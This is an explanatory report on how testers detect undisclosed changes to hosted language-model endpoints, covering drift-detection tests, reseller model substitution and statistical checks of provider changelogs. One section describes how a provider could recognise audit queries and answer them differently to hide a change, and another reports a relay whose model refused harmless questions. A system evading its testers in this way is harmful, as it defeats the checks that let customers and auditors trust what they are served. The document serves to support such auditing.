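The overall rate of 0.86 is rough. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were probably slightly fewer separate events. The real number of changes could be much higher, because the rule doesn't count small ones.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the monitored endpoints served such models, but the rate per endpoint was also higher. If the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure all served closed models, open-weight models had 34 suspected changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year, while closed models had 3 in 11.3, or about 0.3. Anyone can download open weights and check that the file hasn't changed, but this check can't detect a change in how a host serves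 them.

OpenAI's lack of flagged changes is unlikely to be luck. At the average rate, its endpoints would have had about six, and the probability of having none would be only 0.3%. OpenAI may have made fewer changes, or its changes may have been too small for the rule to flag. Between June and December, the rule flagged no changes on OpenAI's endpoint for a dated version of GPT-4o, but it flagged one on Azure's GPT-4o endpoint. The Azure endpoint's name had no date, so it may have been an alias that moved to a newer version.

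The published plots show that a different token became the most likely first token of DeepSeek-R1's reply at Crusoe. On one Chutes endpoint, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, so the test correctly detected a change even though the weights had probably not changed. The test also flagged three changes in Nebius's endpoint for Hermes 4 405B between August and October.

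Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers to confirm and describe suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers asked in June and July 2025, so the answers couldn't have covered the changes they saw later.

All 37 changes remain unconfirmed. Chauvin and colleagues conclude that undisclosed changes are pervasive, which goes further than their evidence. The alarms are strong evidence that outputs shifted, but the study reports no comparison of the alarm dates with the providers' public changelogs, so the providers may have announced some of the changes.

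### Alarms that matched a changelog

A second monitoring study did make that comparison. In early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They applied their persistence rule, which requires at least four days on either side of a change.

Eight endpoints met this rule, which is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. That is nearly three times the rate from 2025, even though changes in the first or last few days of the study couldn't have counted. The two studies used different endpoints, tests and thresholds, so the difference isn't good evidence that hosts had become less stable.

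One of the eight alarms matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January, the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model twice the size. B3IT detected the switch from the answers alone.

Two more alarms, for DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may have a similar explanation. Together AI redirected requests for that model to the newer DeepSeek-V3.1, according to its changelog for 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that other hosts may have made the same swap. This is plausible, since hosts have similar reasons to retire an old model. But Together AI's changelog covers only its own service, so it can't confirm a change at another company.

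The Mistral match is the closest anyone has come to checking alarms on a live service against a provider's own record of changes, but it falls far short of testing whether such a record is complete.

The change was very easy to detect, since many cruder tests can distinguish a 7-billion-parameter model from a newer one with 14 billion. The match is therefore weak evidence that B3IT would detect a logged change of precision or a new line in a system prompt.

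Chauvin and colleagues also checked only whether each alarm had an entry that could explain it. They did not count how many of the relevant entries from those 23 days had set off an alarm, so nobody knows the test's power on live services, meaning the share of changes it detects.

Together AI's changelog is a documentation page that the company can edit at any time, unlike an append-only log. The study doesn't explain the other five alarms. They don't show that anyone left out an entry, since the hosts may never have promised to record that kind of change.

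### A public dashboard

Leshin and colleagues publish the alarms from their monitoring system on a public website, Stability Arena. The system typically samples each endpoint every few hours, and the site lists every detected change beside ordinary measurements such as response times and error rates. Project VAIL, the group behind the site, says in *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting* that the site covers AI developers, large and small cloud companies, and routers that pass requests on to other hosts. The group describes the site as an early map of the industry and "not a report card".

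Stability Arena also compares hosts that serve the same model. For each host, it measures how far its answers are from the pooled answers of all the others, then divides that distance by the median distance across hosts. A host with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from the rest as the median host.

This comparison can help someone checking a log by showing which host changed. If one host switches to a quantized copy, its ratio should rise while the others stay roughly the same. But if every host makes the same change on the same day, the ratios may hardly move, so the site also needs the comparison over time.

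Hosts of the same model can also be told apart by their outputs. On 27 and 28 November 2025, Leshin and colleagues compared samples of Moonshot's Kimi K2 from several hosts, and each host's samples were closest to other samples from the same host. Testing a host's outputs might therefore show that it had begun forwarding requests to a competitor without disclosing it, even if the model was the same.

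Parasail attributed its December 2025 alarm to a switch to another hardware provider. This is the only case in these studies where a provider told the researchers what had caused an alarm.

### Resellers that serve a different model

Services that resell access to other companies' models have the highest failure rates. Audits of these services normally compare them with the developer's own endpoint at about the same time. Miao and colleagues ask whether a reseller's answers are consistent with those of the model it advertises.

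Whether a service runs the model it claims to run is a separate question from whether its log is missing changes. If a reseller has answered requests for GPT-5 with a small open-weight model since it opened, its claim is false, but there is no unlogged change to find because it hasn't changed anything. A reseller that passes every request to GPT-5 could still fail to record a new system prompt.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers. They then audited three by running the LLMmap fingerprint on eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints.

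Eleven of the 24 (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from those of the official endpoint. At two of the resellers, "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4 9B, a small open-weight model.

The real share of substitutions may well be lower than 46%. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that swap. LLMmap also misidentified the model at 5 of 16 unchanged endpoints in the *KBF* experiments. Zhang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3% in their controlled check, but that check included only three endpoints that served the advertised model.

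They also ran the MMD test on answers to four benchmarks and found a difference from the official endpoint in 40 of 66 comparisons. At a 5% threshold, about three would be expected by chance. The resellers' answers therefore clearly differed, even where the model's identity is uncertain.

A service can pass an identity check and still perform very differently from the official one. The fingerprint for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but on a set of medical exam questions each reseller scored about 37%, compared with 84% for the official endpoint. Something other than the model's name was probably different, perhaps a hidden system prompt or a limit on reasoning, but the audit couldn't determine the cause.

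Zhang and colleagues say their measurements can't establish whether the resellers switched models over time. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*. They tested 20 relays in October 2026 and retested most of them 11 to 18 days later.

The relays sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official endpoint usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the share of correct answers with the official endpoint's share. They flagged a relay if the difference was statistically significant, or if it was at least 20 percentage points and nearly significant.

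In the first round, the tests flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. At one cheap relay, Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% on the official endpoint.

Wu and colleagues simulated substitutions by mixing official answers with answers from cheaper models. The test always caught a complete replacement of Astra by the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, but when Luna supplied only a quarter of the answers, it caught the mixture 4% of the time. It raised no alarms in 1,000 simulated comparisons between two sets of official answers.

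The second round covered 35 combinations of relay and model.

| Result in the two rounds | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Flagged both times | 9 |
| Flagged only the first time | 5 |
| Flagged only the second time | 2 |
| Never flagged | 19 |

Seven of the 35 changed status within three weeks, but not all of these are real changes. Three of the five that lost their flag had shown gaps of less than 9 percentage points, and the official endpoints' scores moved by up to 4 points between collections. The researchers didn't repeat the test on an official endpoint to see how often a result changes by itself.

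Two combinations gained a flag in the second round. One relay's version of Astra had matched the official score in the first round but fell 25 points behind in the second. Some of its answers said the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature hadn't been awarded yet, while other answers to the same questions were correct. This would make sense if the relay had begun sending some of its traffic to an older model. At the other relay, Claude Opus 5 refused to answer harmless questions in 29 of 135 requests, compared with once on the official endpoint. The score gap disappeared when the researchers excluded the refusals, so a new filter or system prompt is at least as likely an explanation as a different model.

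Both look like changes that a configuration log should record, although Wu and colleagues found them with a test designed to check answer quality. They don't claim to know the cause of either. They don't name the relays, so nobody else can compare the dates with anything the companies published.

Token counts also suggested altered configurations. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official endpoint. On one question, the official endpoint reported 36 and three relays reported about 4,400. Either a hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain a fixed surplus of that size. The researchers could check their account balance on one of these relays, and found that it had charged them for the extra tokens.

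Commercial websites also rank relays. One industry group reported monitoring 171 endpoints for 14 days. Wu and colleagues found that public descriptions of the ranking sites lacked the validation data and false-alarm rates needed to treat the sites' scores as proof of which model a relay serves.

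## When does an alarm show that a log entry is missing?

An alarm from one of these tests is evidence about a service's outputs. It shows that the provider left something out of the log only if four conditions hold.

| What has to be true | Evidence the tester needs |
|---|---|
| The outputs shifted | A test with a known false-alarm rate, and ideally a repeat test that agrees |
| The shift wasn't noise from load or hardware | Measurements of how much the endpoint varies when nobody changes it |
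| The cause is something the log must record | A written rule about what goes in the log, and some evidence of the cause |
| No entry explains the shift | An estimated date for the change, and entries that say what they affect |

This chain is an inference from what the tests measure, as none of the studies of AI services states it explicitly. The uncertainty grows with each step, so a tester who is 90% sure of each step, given the steps before it, is only 66% sure that an entry is missing.

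### A shift that nobody can explain

A result in Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) shows how hard the later steps are. Facchini had language models act as venture capital investors and decide how much to invest in a startup. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. On 14 September 2026, Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 favoured founders from elite universities by 0.71 standard deviations. On 18 October, with the same code, settings and model name, the figure was 0.88. The increase was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.009).

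The shift may have been noise. Facchini repeated the measurement only once, so nobody knows how much it varies between two ordinary runs. In the October run, the first 5 repetitions took 48 minutes and the other 20 took 18, so the load on the servers may also have changed partway through. Facchini doesn't claim to know whether the model changed.

The results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol show why the tester needs that information. Its preference for elite founders moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run. Facchini therefore attributes its later drop, from 0.34 to 0.17 over the same five weeks, to the model's instability, even though the drop looks bigger than Claude's change.

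Even if Claude's shift was real, Anthropic may not have broken any promise. The company says its fixed model versions don't change, but it excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings from that commitment. Facchini searched the public documents of five model developers and one host and found no entry reporting a change in those weeks, though no rule clearly required one.

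### What the log must record

Whether an alarm shows that a log entry is missing depends as much on the logging rule as on the statistics. Abraham and Bucknall propose several rules, two of which would lead to quite different conclusions from the same alarm. Under their component triggers, a provider must log any change to the system layer, such as a new system prompt or filter, within a fixed time. Under their drift triggers, a provider must update its documentation whenever the model's behaviour on a large set of prompts changes by more than a calibrated amount, whatever the cause.

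With a drift trigger, a tester who has shown a large enough shift on the agreed prompts doesn't need to know what caused it. With component triggers, whether an entry was required depends on the cause. These triggers wouldn't have required an entry for Parasail's switch to another hardware provider, because hardware isn't part of the system layer. New weights aren't part of that layer either, so a provider would have to disclose them under one of the other triggers.

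Chauvin and colleagues take the simplest position, that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs. This would remove the need to identify causes, but it would also require providers to log events they may not notice, such as a small numerical difference after a driver update.

When the cause matters, a tester can narrow it down without the provider's help. A shift across all of a provider's endpoints in the same hour probably comes from shared hardware or software, while a shift on one endpoint is more likely to involve that model. Stable fingerprints and input token counts can also help. None of this is proof, and a tester will often have to report that something changed without knowing whether the log should contain it.

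### When did the change happen?

The tester needs the date of a change to look for its log entry, but the time of the alarm is only the latest possible date. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) points out that an alarm shows at most that a change came earlier, and that the alarm may be false.

With rolling windows, the time of the alarm also depends on the size of the change. Suppose a change raises the average logprob gap, S, by 2.0 in total, and the tester uses the 24-hour windows from Chauvin and colleagues' hourly monitoring. Ignoring noise, S rises by a twenty-fourth of that every hour, so it reaches the threshold of 1.0 after 12 hours. A smaller change of 1.2 takes 20 hours. In both cases S peaks after 24 hours, so the tester should date the change by subtracting 24 hours from the time of the peak.

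A CUSUM chart also estimates when the change happened, usually as the point just after its running total was last at zero. In the earlier example, the total was last at zero on day 3 and the alarm came on day 7, which suggests that the change happened on day 4.

These are single best guesses, and a tester who is about to accuse a provider needs a range. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) describes a way to get one without assuming a particular distribution for the data. The method checks each possible date and drops those that are inconsistent with the data. If the alarm came after a real change, the remaining set contains the true date with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%. The method also returns a set of dates after a false alarm, so the set is not evidence that a change occurred.

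If the rules give a provider three days to log a change, nobody can call an entry missing until those three days are over. Because the log is append-only, a tester who saved its root when the deadline passed can show that an entry added a week later wasn't there in time.

### Chance matches in a busy log

A wide range of dates is a problem if the log has many entries, because one of them will probably fall inside the range by chance. Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015), in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series*, calculated how often this happens. They wanted to know whether floods trigger epidemics, which also raises the question of whether two kinds of event coincide more often than chance would explain.

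Suppose a log has N entries scattered at random over a period T, and the tester accepts any entry within a window of length w as an explanation. One entry misses the window with probability 1 − w/T, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − w/T)ᴺ. The probability of at least one chance match is therefore

1 − (1 − w/T)ᴺ ≈ 1 − exp(−rw)

where r is the number of entries per day, N/T, and w is in days.

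| Entries in the log | Window of one day | Window of one week |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 3% | 21% |
| One a week | 13% | 63% |
| One a day | 63% | 99.9% |
| Five a day | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

With five entries a day, nearly every alarm, true or false, has a log entry that appears to explain it, so the tester would almost never find a missing entry. Infrequent sampling causes a similar problem. Samples collected a month apart leave a 30-day window, and even with one entry a week, the chance of a spurious match is 99%.

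A provider can make spurious matches less likely by listing the affected endpoints in each entry. If it makes five entries a day, spread evenly over 100 endpoints, each endpoint gets one every 20 days, and the chance of a spurious match within a day falls from 99.3% to 5%. The provider should also record which component changed and what customers might notice. A tester who sees a shift in the reply to "x" can then rule out an entry about a new filter for questions on explosives.

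Abraham and Bucknall's working definition of a silent update covers any change without a disclosure that links it to a specific version and an effective date. By that standard, an entry that reads only "performance improvements" doesn't count as such a disclosure. If it did, a provider could publish one every day and use it to explain any alarm.

Donges and colleagues also give a way to test whether there are more matches than chance would produce. If each of 40 alarms is equally likely to match an entry by chance, the number of chance matches follows a binomial distribution. With one entry a week and a one-day window, the tester should expect about 5 chance matches, so 30 matches would be strong evidence that the alarms and entries reflect the same events. With one entry a day, the tester should expect about 25, and 30 or more would occur 8% of the time even if the alarms were unrelated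 to the log.

The formula assumes that entries arrive at random, but providers tend to release several changes together. Bunched entries cover fewer days than random entries at the same average rate, so a randomly timed alarm is less likely to land near one. When data come in bursts, Donges and colleagues suggest simulating events with realistic gaps. A tester could do that by keeping the log's real dates and repeatedly moving the alarms to random dates.

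### How complete is the log?

A single alarm usually leaves some doubt about whether a log entry is missing, but a large number of alarms can be used to estimate how much the log leaves out. None of the studies of live services has tried to make this estimate, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a tester monitors 50 endpoints for a year. The log has two entries for each endpoint, and every entry names its endpoint. With a one-day window, the chance that an alarm matches an entry by coincidence is about 0.5%, which is small enough to ignore. The tester gets 40 alarms and expects 4 to be false, based on the test's false-alarm rate, which leaves 36 real changes. Log entries match 30 alarms, so the provider logged 30 of 36 detectable changes, or about 83%.

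The estimate is rough. Even if exactly 4 alarms were false, a 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 68% to 92%. The number of false alarms is also uncertain. When the expected number is 4, the actual number will be from 1 to 8 about 96% of the time, and this variation alone moves the estimate between 77% and 94%.

The estimate also depends on those endpoint names. Without them, any of the same 100 entries could explain any alarm, and the chance of a spurious match would rise to 24%. About 27 of the 30 matches would then be genuine, and the estimate would drop to 75%.

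Capture-recapture extends the estimate to changes that nobody detected. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count how many are already marked. If a quarter of the second group are marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* (Tassi, le Meur and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine studies that used the method to estimate how many cases of a disease French hospital and insurance records miss. According to *Estimating the completeness of death registration*, demographers use it to estimate how many deaths go unregistered.

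Here the log is one catch and the tests are the other. If n₁ is the number of logged changes, n₂ the number of detected ones and m the number in both groups, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 100 × 36 / 30 = 120

| | In the log | Not in the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Not detected | 70 | 14 (estimated) | 84 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 120 |

The tester found 6 unlogged changes, and the method suggests that both the log and the tests missed another 14. This estimate relies on the assumption that the log contains the same share of undetected changes as of detected ones. Under that assumption, the log contains 83% of all changes. The confidence interval for this share is 68% to 92%, which corresponds to a total of 109 to 147 changes.

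Tassi and colleagues list the conditions the method requires, and each has a counterpart in a configuration log. One condition is that all the cases are real. If one source contains false cases, the estimated total is too high by a factor of one divided by the share of that source's cases that are real. A tester who forgot to remove the 4 false alarms would get 100 × 40 / 30, or 133 changes instead of 120, and would conclude that the log was 75% complete.

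The tester also has to match the two sources correctly. If log entries had the wrong dates for 5 of the 30 matched changes, the tester would find only 25 matches, the estimated total would rise to 144, and the log would look 69% complete. False matches lower the estimated total and make the log look more complete than it is.

Abraham and Bucknall suggest measuring a coverage gap, the share of deployed versions with no changelog entry. They also propose a persistence gap, the share of retired versions without a deprecation notice, and a granularity gap, the ratio of deployment changes to documented behavioural updates. They haven't measured any of the three, because that would take long and continuous monitoring. A tester can count named versions from a provider's own model list, but a change that keeps the old name won't appear there. Output tests could detect some of those changes. In the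 example, the coverage gap would be 17% if the tester treated each change as a new version.

### Why the estimate is probably too generous

The method's weakest assumption is that logged and unlogged changes are equally likely to be detected. A provider is much more likely to announce a new model than a small edit to a system prompt, and a new model is also much easier to detect. The changes that are both logged and detected will therefore tend to be large, and many small changes will be neither logged nor detected.

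Evidence on providers' disclosures suggests that this is a real problem. Abraham and Bucknall found that changelogs cover launches better than changes in behaviour. Facchini found a similar divide in the documents from October 2026. Providers gave dates for replacing, redirecting or retiring a model, but hardly ever for changing how they served the same one. For example, OpenAI says that its infrastructure settings change a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but the documents don't date those changes.

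Suppose a provider makes 100 large changes and 100 small ones, with these rates of logging and detection.

| | Changes made | Logged | Detected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| Small | 100 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 60 | 48 |

The tester sees only the bottom row, without the true total. They estimate 120 × 60 / 48 = 150 changes and conclude that the log is 80% complete. In fact there were 200 changes, and the log has 60% of them.

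Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with mild illness. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* notes that milder cases of whooping cough in older patients are less likely to be tested, to test positive or to be reported. It uses an estimator designed to give a lower limit for the total. A tester should probably also read the figure of 120 changes as a minimum.

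Tassi and colleagues recommend splitting the data into groups in which every case is about equally likely to appear in a given source. In the example, separate estimates for large and small changes would each be exactly 100. But the tester would have to sort log entries and alarms by the same measure, which is hard because the log doesn't record how far the outputs moved and the tester can't tell from an alarm what caused it. Splitting by endpoint or month is easy, but it solves the problem only if large changes cluster on certain endpoints or in certain months.

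They also recommend using at least three sources, because with only two the tester can't tell whether the sources depend on each other. Only one of the nine studies they reviewed did this. Customer complaints could be a third source. Among the changes that customers reported, the tester would check whether the logged ones had set off alarms more often than the unlogged ones. But customers, too, mostly notice large changes, so this check would reveal little about small ones.

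The bias could also go the other way and make a provider look worse than it should. This would happen if the provider logged every small edit but concealed a switch to a cheaper model, because the unlogged change would be the easiest for tests to find. This error is less worrying, since such a provider deserves the attention.

### What a quiet test is worth

Most tests won't raise an alarm. How much the absence of an alarm confirms that the log is complete depends on the test's power and on how likely an unlogged change was before the test.

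Chauvin and colleagues flagged 0.86 changes per endpoint-year in 2025, which works out at about a 7% chance of at least one in any month. That figure includes changes the provider may have announced and leaves out small ones, but it will do as a starting point for the chance of an unlogged change. Suppose a tester compares samples from the start and end of the month with a test that has 77% power and a 1% false-alarm rate. If the test is quiet, the chance that an unlogged change happened anyway is

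(0.07 × 0.23) / (0.07 × 0.23 + 0.93 × 0.99) = 1.7%

The numerator is the probability that a change occurred and the test missed it. The denominator adds the probability that no change occurred and the test raised no alarm. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the chance of an unlogged change from 7% to about 2%. An alarm that no logged change could explain would have raised it to 85%, before accounting for any doubts about the alarm's cause.

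The 77% power is Gao and colleagues' median for the MMD test at a 5% false-alarm rate, and a stricter threshold would lower it. When the test raises no alarm, the strength of that evidence depends heavily on the power and very little on the false-alarm rate itself.

| Power against the change | Chance of an unlogged change after a quiet test |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 3.7% |
| 77% | 1.7% |
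| 99% | 0.1% |

With 10% power, which is roughly what the MMD test achieved against 8-bit quantization of Llama-3.1 8B, a quiet test is almost worthless.

A single figure for power also doesn't show which changes the test can't detect at all. Suppose the 7% consists of a 4% probability of a change that the test detects 77% of the time and a 3% probability of one that it detects only by chance, such as a filter on a topic that the test's prompts don't cover. After a quiet test, the total probability of an unlogged change is still about 4%, and three-quarters of that comes from the kind the test can't detect. A tester should therefore say which kinds of change a quiet result rules out and leave the others at their original probability.

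Repeating a test with the same prompts helps only if the first test missed a change by chance. If a test misses 23% of changes because of unlucky samples, a second test that raises no alarm reduces the remaining risk by about the same factor again. If it misses them because they don't affect its prompts, the second test will miss them too, so using new prompts is better than reusing the old ones.

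### Measuring the test against the log

So far the tester has had to estimate the test's power from experiments on open-weight models. If the log gives precise dates, the tester can get a better estimate by checking whether the test detects each logged change.

Donges and colleagues use two rates that fit this purpose. Their precursor rate is the share of alarms that follow an entry, which here measures how well the log covers detected changes. Their trigger rate is the share of entries that an alarm follows, which measures the test's power on a live service. In the capture-recapture example, the tests caught 30 of 100 logged changes, so their power was 30%. At that power, a month without alarms would be much weaker evidence than the calculation with 77% suggests.

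Some suitable changes are already public. Facchini notes that on 8 October 2026 Google's changelog announced that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash. Any reasonable test should detect a switch like that. The redeployment of Anthropic's Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 is harder to detect, since the company added a new safety filter without changing the weights. A tester who detected Google's switch but missed Anthropic's filter would learn that the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no filter was added. But the model had been unavailable since 12 June, so any other change Anthropic made in those 19 days could also have caused an alarm.

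Advance notice gives the tester time to collect a reference sample before such a change. Together AI, for instance, promises three days' notice before it redirects a model's requests. The tester should also set the threshold before looking at the log entries, or they may choose one that happens to catch the known changes.

The number of logged changes limits how precisely a tester can estimate the test's power. If a test catches 15 of 20 logged prompt edits, the 95% confidence interval for its power against such edits is about 53% to 89%. Entries that couldn't affect the outputs, such as a new price, don't belong in the count. If providers mostly log large changes, the measured power will overstate the test's power against unlogged ones, for the same reason that the completeness estimate is too high.

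Measuring false alarms in the same way, by counting alarms during periods with no log entries, works only if the log is complete, which is what the tester is trying to find out. In the earlier example, 10 alarms had no matching entry. A tester who counted all 10 as false would find 30 real changes, all with matching entries, and conclude that the log was complete.

The tester therefore needs a way to identify false alarms without relying on the log. They can collect two samples within the same hour, alternating requests between them, and compare the results. A configuration change during that hour would affect both samples about equally, so nearly all alarms would be false. This comparison misses noise that appears only between busy and quiet times of day, which the tester can look for by comparing noon with midnight over several days. If the outputs keep moving back and forth with the time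 of day, load is a better explanation than a series of unlogged changes. For an open-weight model, the tester can also run a copy on rented hardware under varying load, where they know the configuration hasn't changed.

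## How much does the check depend on the provider's cooperation?

Every output test needs the provider to answer the tester's requests, and some tests need more. B3IT and the MMD test work on plain text. Log probability tracking needs numbers that only some endpoints return, and the strictest comparison needs a random seed that the tester and the provider share. More help from the provider usually lets a tester find smaller changes, but the tester may also have to trust the provider more.

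### Plain text from an ordinary account

Anyone with a customer account can run the black-box tests, but ordinary service features can interfere, such as rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. When Chauvin and colleagues tried all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter in 2025, 103 returned no usable answer, many because of rate limits. In their later monitoring with B3IT, they hit the limits only occasionally, and repeating the refused requests cost nothing extra.

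Rate limits matter more for large tests. B3IT sends 15 requests per check, but finding Anthropic's 2025 routing fault during its worst hour would have taken about 9,800 answers, or 163 a minute. An ordinary account may not allow that rate.

Some services also set a minimum length for answers. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. Testers can afford the extra output. At the prices used for the earlier cost figures, one request an hour would cost up to $1.72 a year instead of $0.14, and hourly testing with B3IT would cost up to $26 instead of $2.20.

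Hidden reasoning is harder to work around because paying for more tokens doesn't help. It made B3IT fail on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints. Services for agents can hide all the text when a model calls a tool, which leaves only tests of tool choice such as *AgentProv*.

### Terms of service

Testing can also break a contract. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six model providers have terms that may restrict benchmarking, but only Cohere's do so explicitly, ruling out use for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products. Among the hosts, Together AI forbids benchmarking, although its changelog contained the one entry that matched a B3IT alarm.

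It isn't clear that these clauses cover a test for changes, since someone checking whether a service is the same as last month isn't building a rival product or ranking the service against others. But a provider can close the account without having to win that argument in court. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under its competing-product clause, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. The case shows that at least one provider has enforced such a clause, but it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic auditor, because OpenAI is a direct competitor.

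Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal rule to protect good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period.

If testers had to give notice before a test, the provider would know when to expect it, so notice afterwards would be better. The ban on commercial aims could exclude businesses that check their own suppliers and companies that sell monitoring. Protection from lawsuits would be of limited use to a long-running monitor if the provider could still close the monitor's account.

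### When a provider wants to hide a change

The calculations so far assume that testers get the same service as everyone else. A provider that could recognise test queries could answer them differently, and a test that found no change would then show only that the tester's own answers hadn't changed. *Trust from afar*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, concludes that no statistical test alone can rule this out.

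A test that finds no change barely changes the probability that the provider made a change and hid it from testers, or made one that doesn't affect the responses to the test's prompts. The result is therefore weaker evidence against deliberate concealment than against a careless failure to log a change.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that concealment would be risky for the provider, because treating test queries differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and discovery would damage its reputation more than the undisclosed update itself. This argument is weaker when concealment is unlikely to be noticed, but testers can make detection more likely.

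Testers can use queries that resemble ordinary use, and Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based test to do this. Such queries cost more, because log probability tracking and B3IT are cheap partly because they use very short prompts that few customers would send.

Using varied queries also helps. In experiments with GPT-2, an old and very small model, *Trust from afar* found that detection depended more on the choice of queries than on how the model had changed. A system built to switch models during tests went undetected when the queries were all of one narrow kind, but a single test with mixed queries detected it. A modern service could require a very different number of queries.

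Testers can also keep their prompts private and replace them regularly. Abraham and Bucknall suggest this for their drift triggers, since a provider might otherwise keep its service's behaviour steady on the official prompts while that behaviour drifted on others. They expect this to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

Rotation complicates a comparison over time, because the tester needs earlier answers to each new set of prompts. The tester can solve this by collecting a larger reference sample at the start. A year of monthly tests, with 25 fresh prompts each time and ten answers per prompt, requires 3,000 reference answers instead of 250. At the highest price in Gao and colleagues' audits, 3,000 answers cost about $1.70. A real change to the service makes the unused part of the reference obsolete, so the tester has to collect it again.

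Private prompts make it harder for others to trust the tester, who might have tried many sets and reported only the one that raised an alarm. The tester can address this by publishing a hash of the prompts before the test and revealing the prompts after retiring them.

Many independent testers are harder to recognise than one. If a provider had an 80% chance of recognising each of ten testers, independently of the others, it would have only an 11% chance of recognising them all. The chances would be correlated in practice, though, especially if everyone used the same software. More testers also produce more false alarms, so a lone alarm needs a repeat test. But if well-known monitors keep finding no change while several unknown testers find the same shift, that is evidence that the testers aren't all getting the same service.

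### Tests on existing traffic

A customer that already saves its prompts and answers could look for changes in them without sending extra queries. *READER* (2026), a paper on identifying models from everyday use, takes this approach and adds up evidence as more interactions arrive.

Changes in the answers are hard to interpret because the prompts change too. Suppose answers about code average 600 words and all other answers average 200. If the share of requests about code rises from 30% to 50%, the average answer grows from 320 words to 400, even though the service hasn't changed. The company has to compare answers to similar requests, for example by testing each kind of request separately. With an open-weight model, it can instead use a trusted copy to calculate how probable each answer was, given its prompt.

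In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, also presented at ICML in 2026, Kim and Lee measured how much an auditor can learn without choosing the prompts. They asked whether an endpoint serves a derivative of a known model, such as a fine-tuned copy. Their score uses the likelihood of the answers, so the endpoint must return one log probability for each token. Across 182 variants from six model families, the score separated derivatives from other models in the same family with an AUC of 0.85 to 1.00.

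Results in that range are useful for deciding where to look more closely. But the score couldn't identify which derivative the endpoint was serving, and it failed when the provider used an adversarial system prompt. The score also required log probabilities, though text-comparison methods were still usable without them when the auditor knew the prompts. Kim and Lee conclude that passive evidence is good enough for triage but not for enforcement.

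For someone checking a log, the score's most serious limit is that it can't tell derivatives apart. Most changes that a log should record replace one version of a model with a close relative, and the score would often treat both as a match. A company with its own traffic is in a better position than Kim and Lee's auditor because it knows its past prompts and can resend some of them when it suspects a change.

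### Log probabilities can disappear

A provider can cooperate modestly by returning log probabilities, which makes tests much cheaper and more sensitive. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter in 2025 returned them. Among the providers of those endpoints, Fireworks AI and Azure gave values for the 5 most likely tokens, xAI for 8 and the rest for 20.

Some of the largest developers have since reduced access. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log probabilities but the newer models did not. According to the reply, this is intended, and log probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models". Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describe requests that had worked until that day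 and then returned an error.

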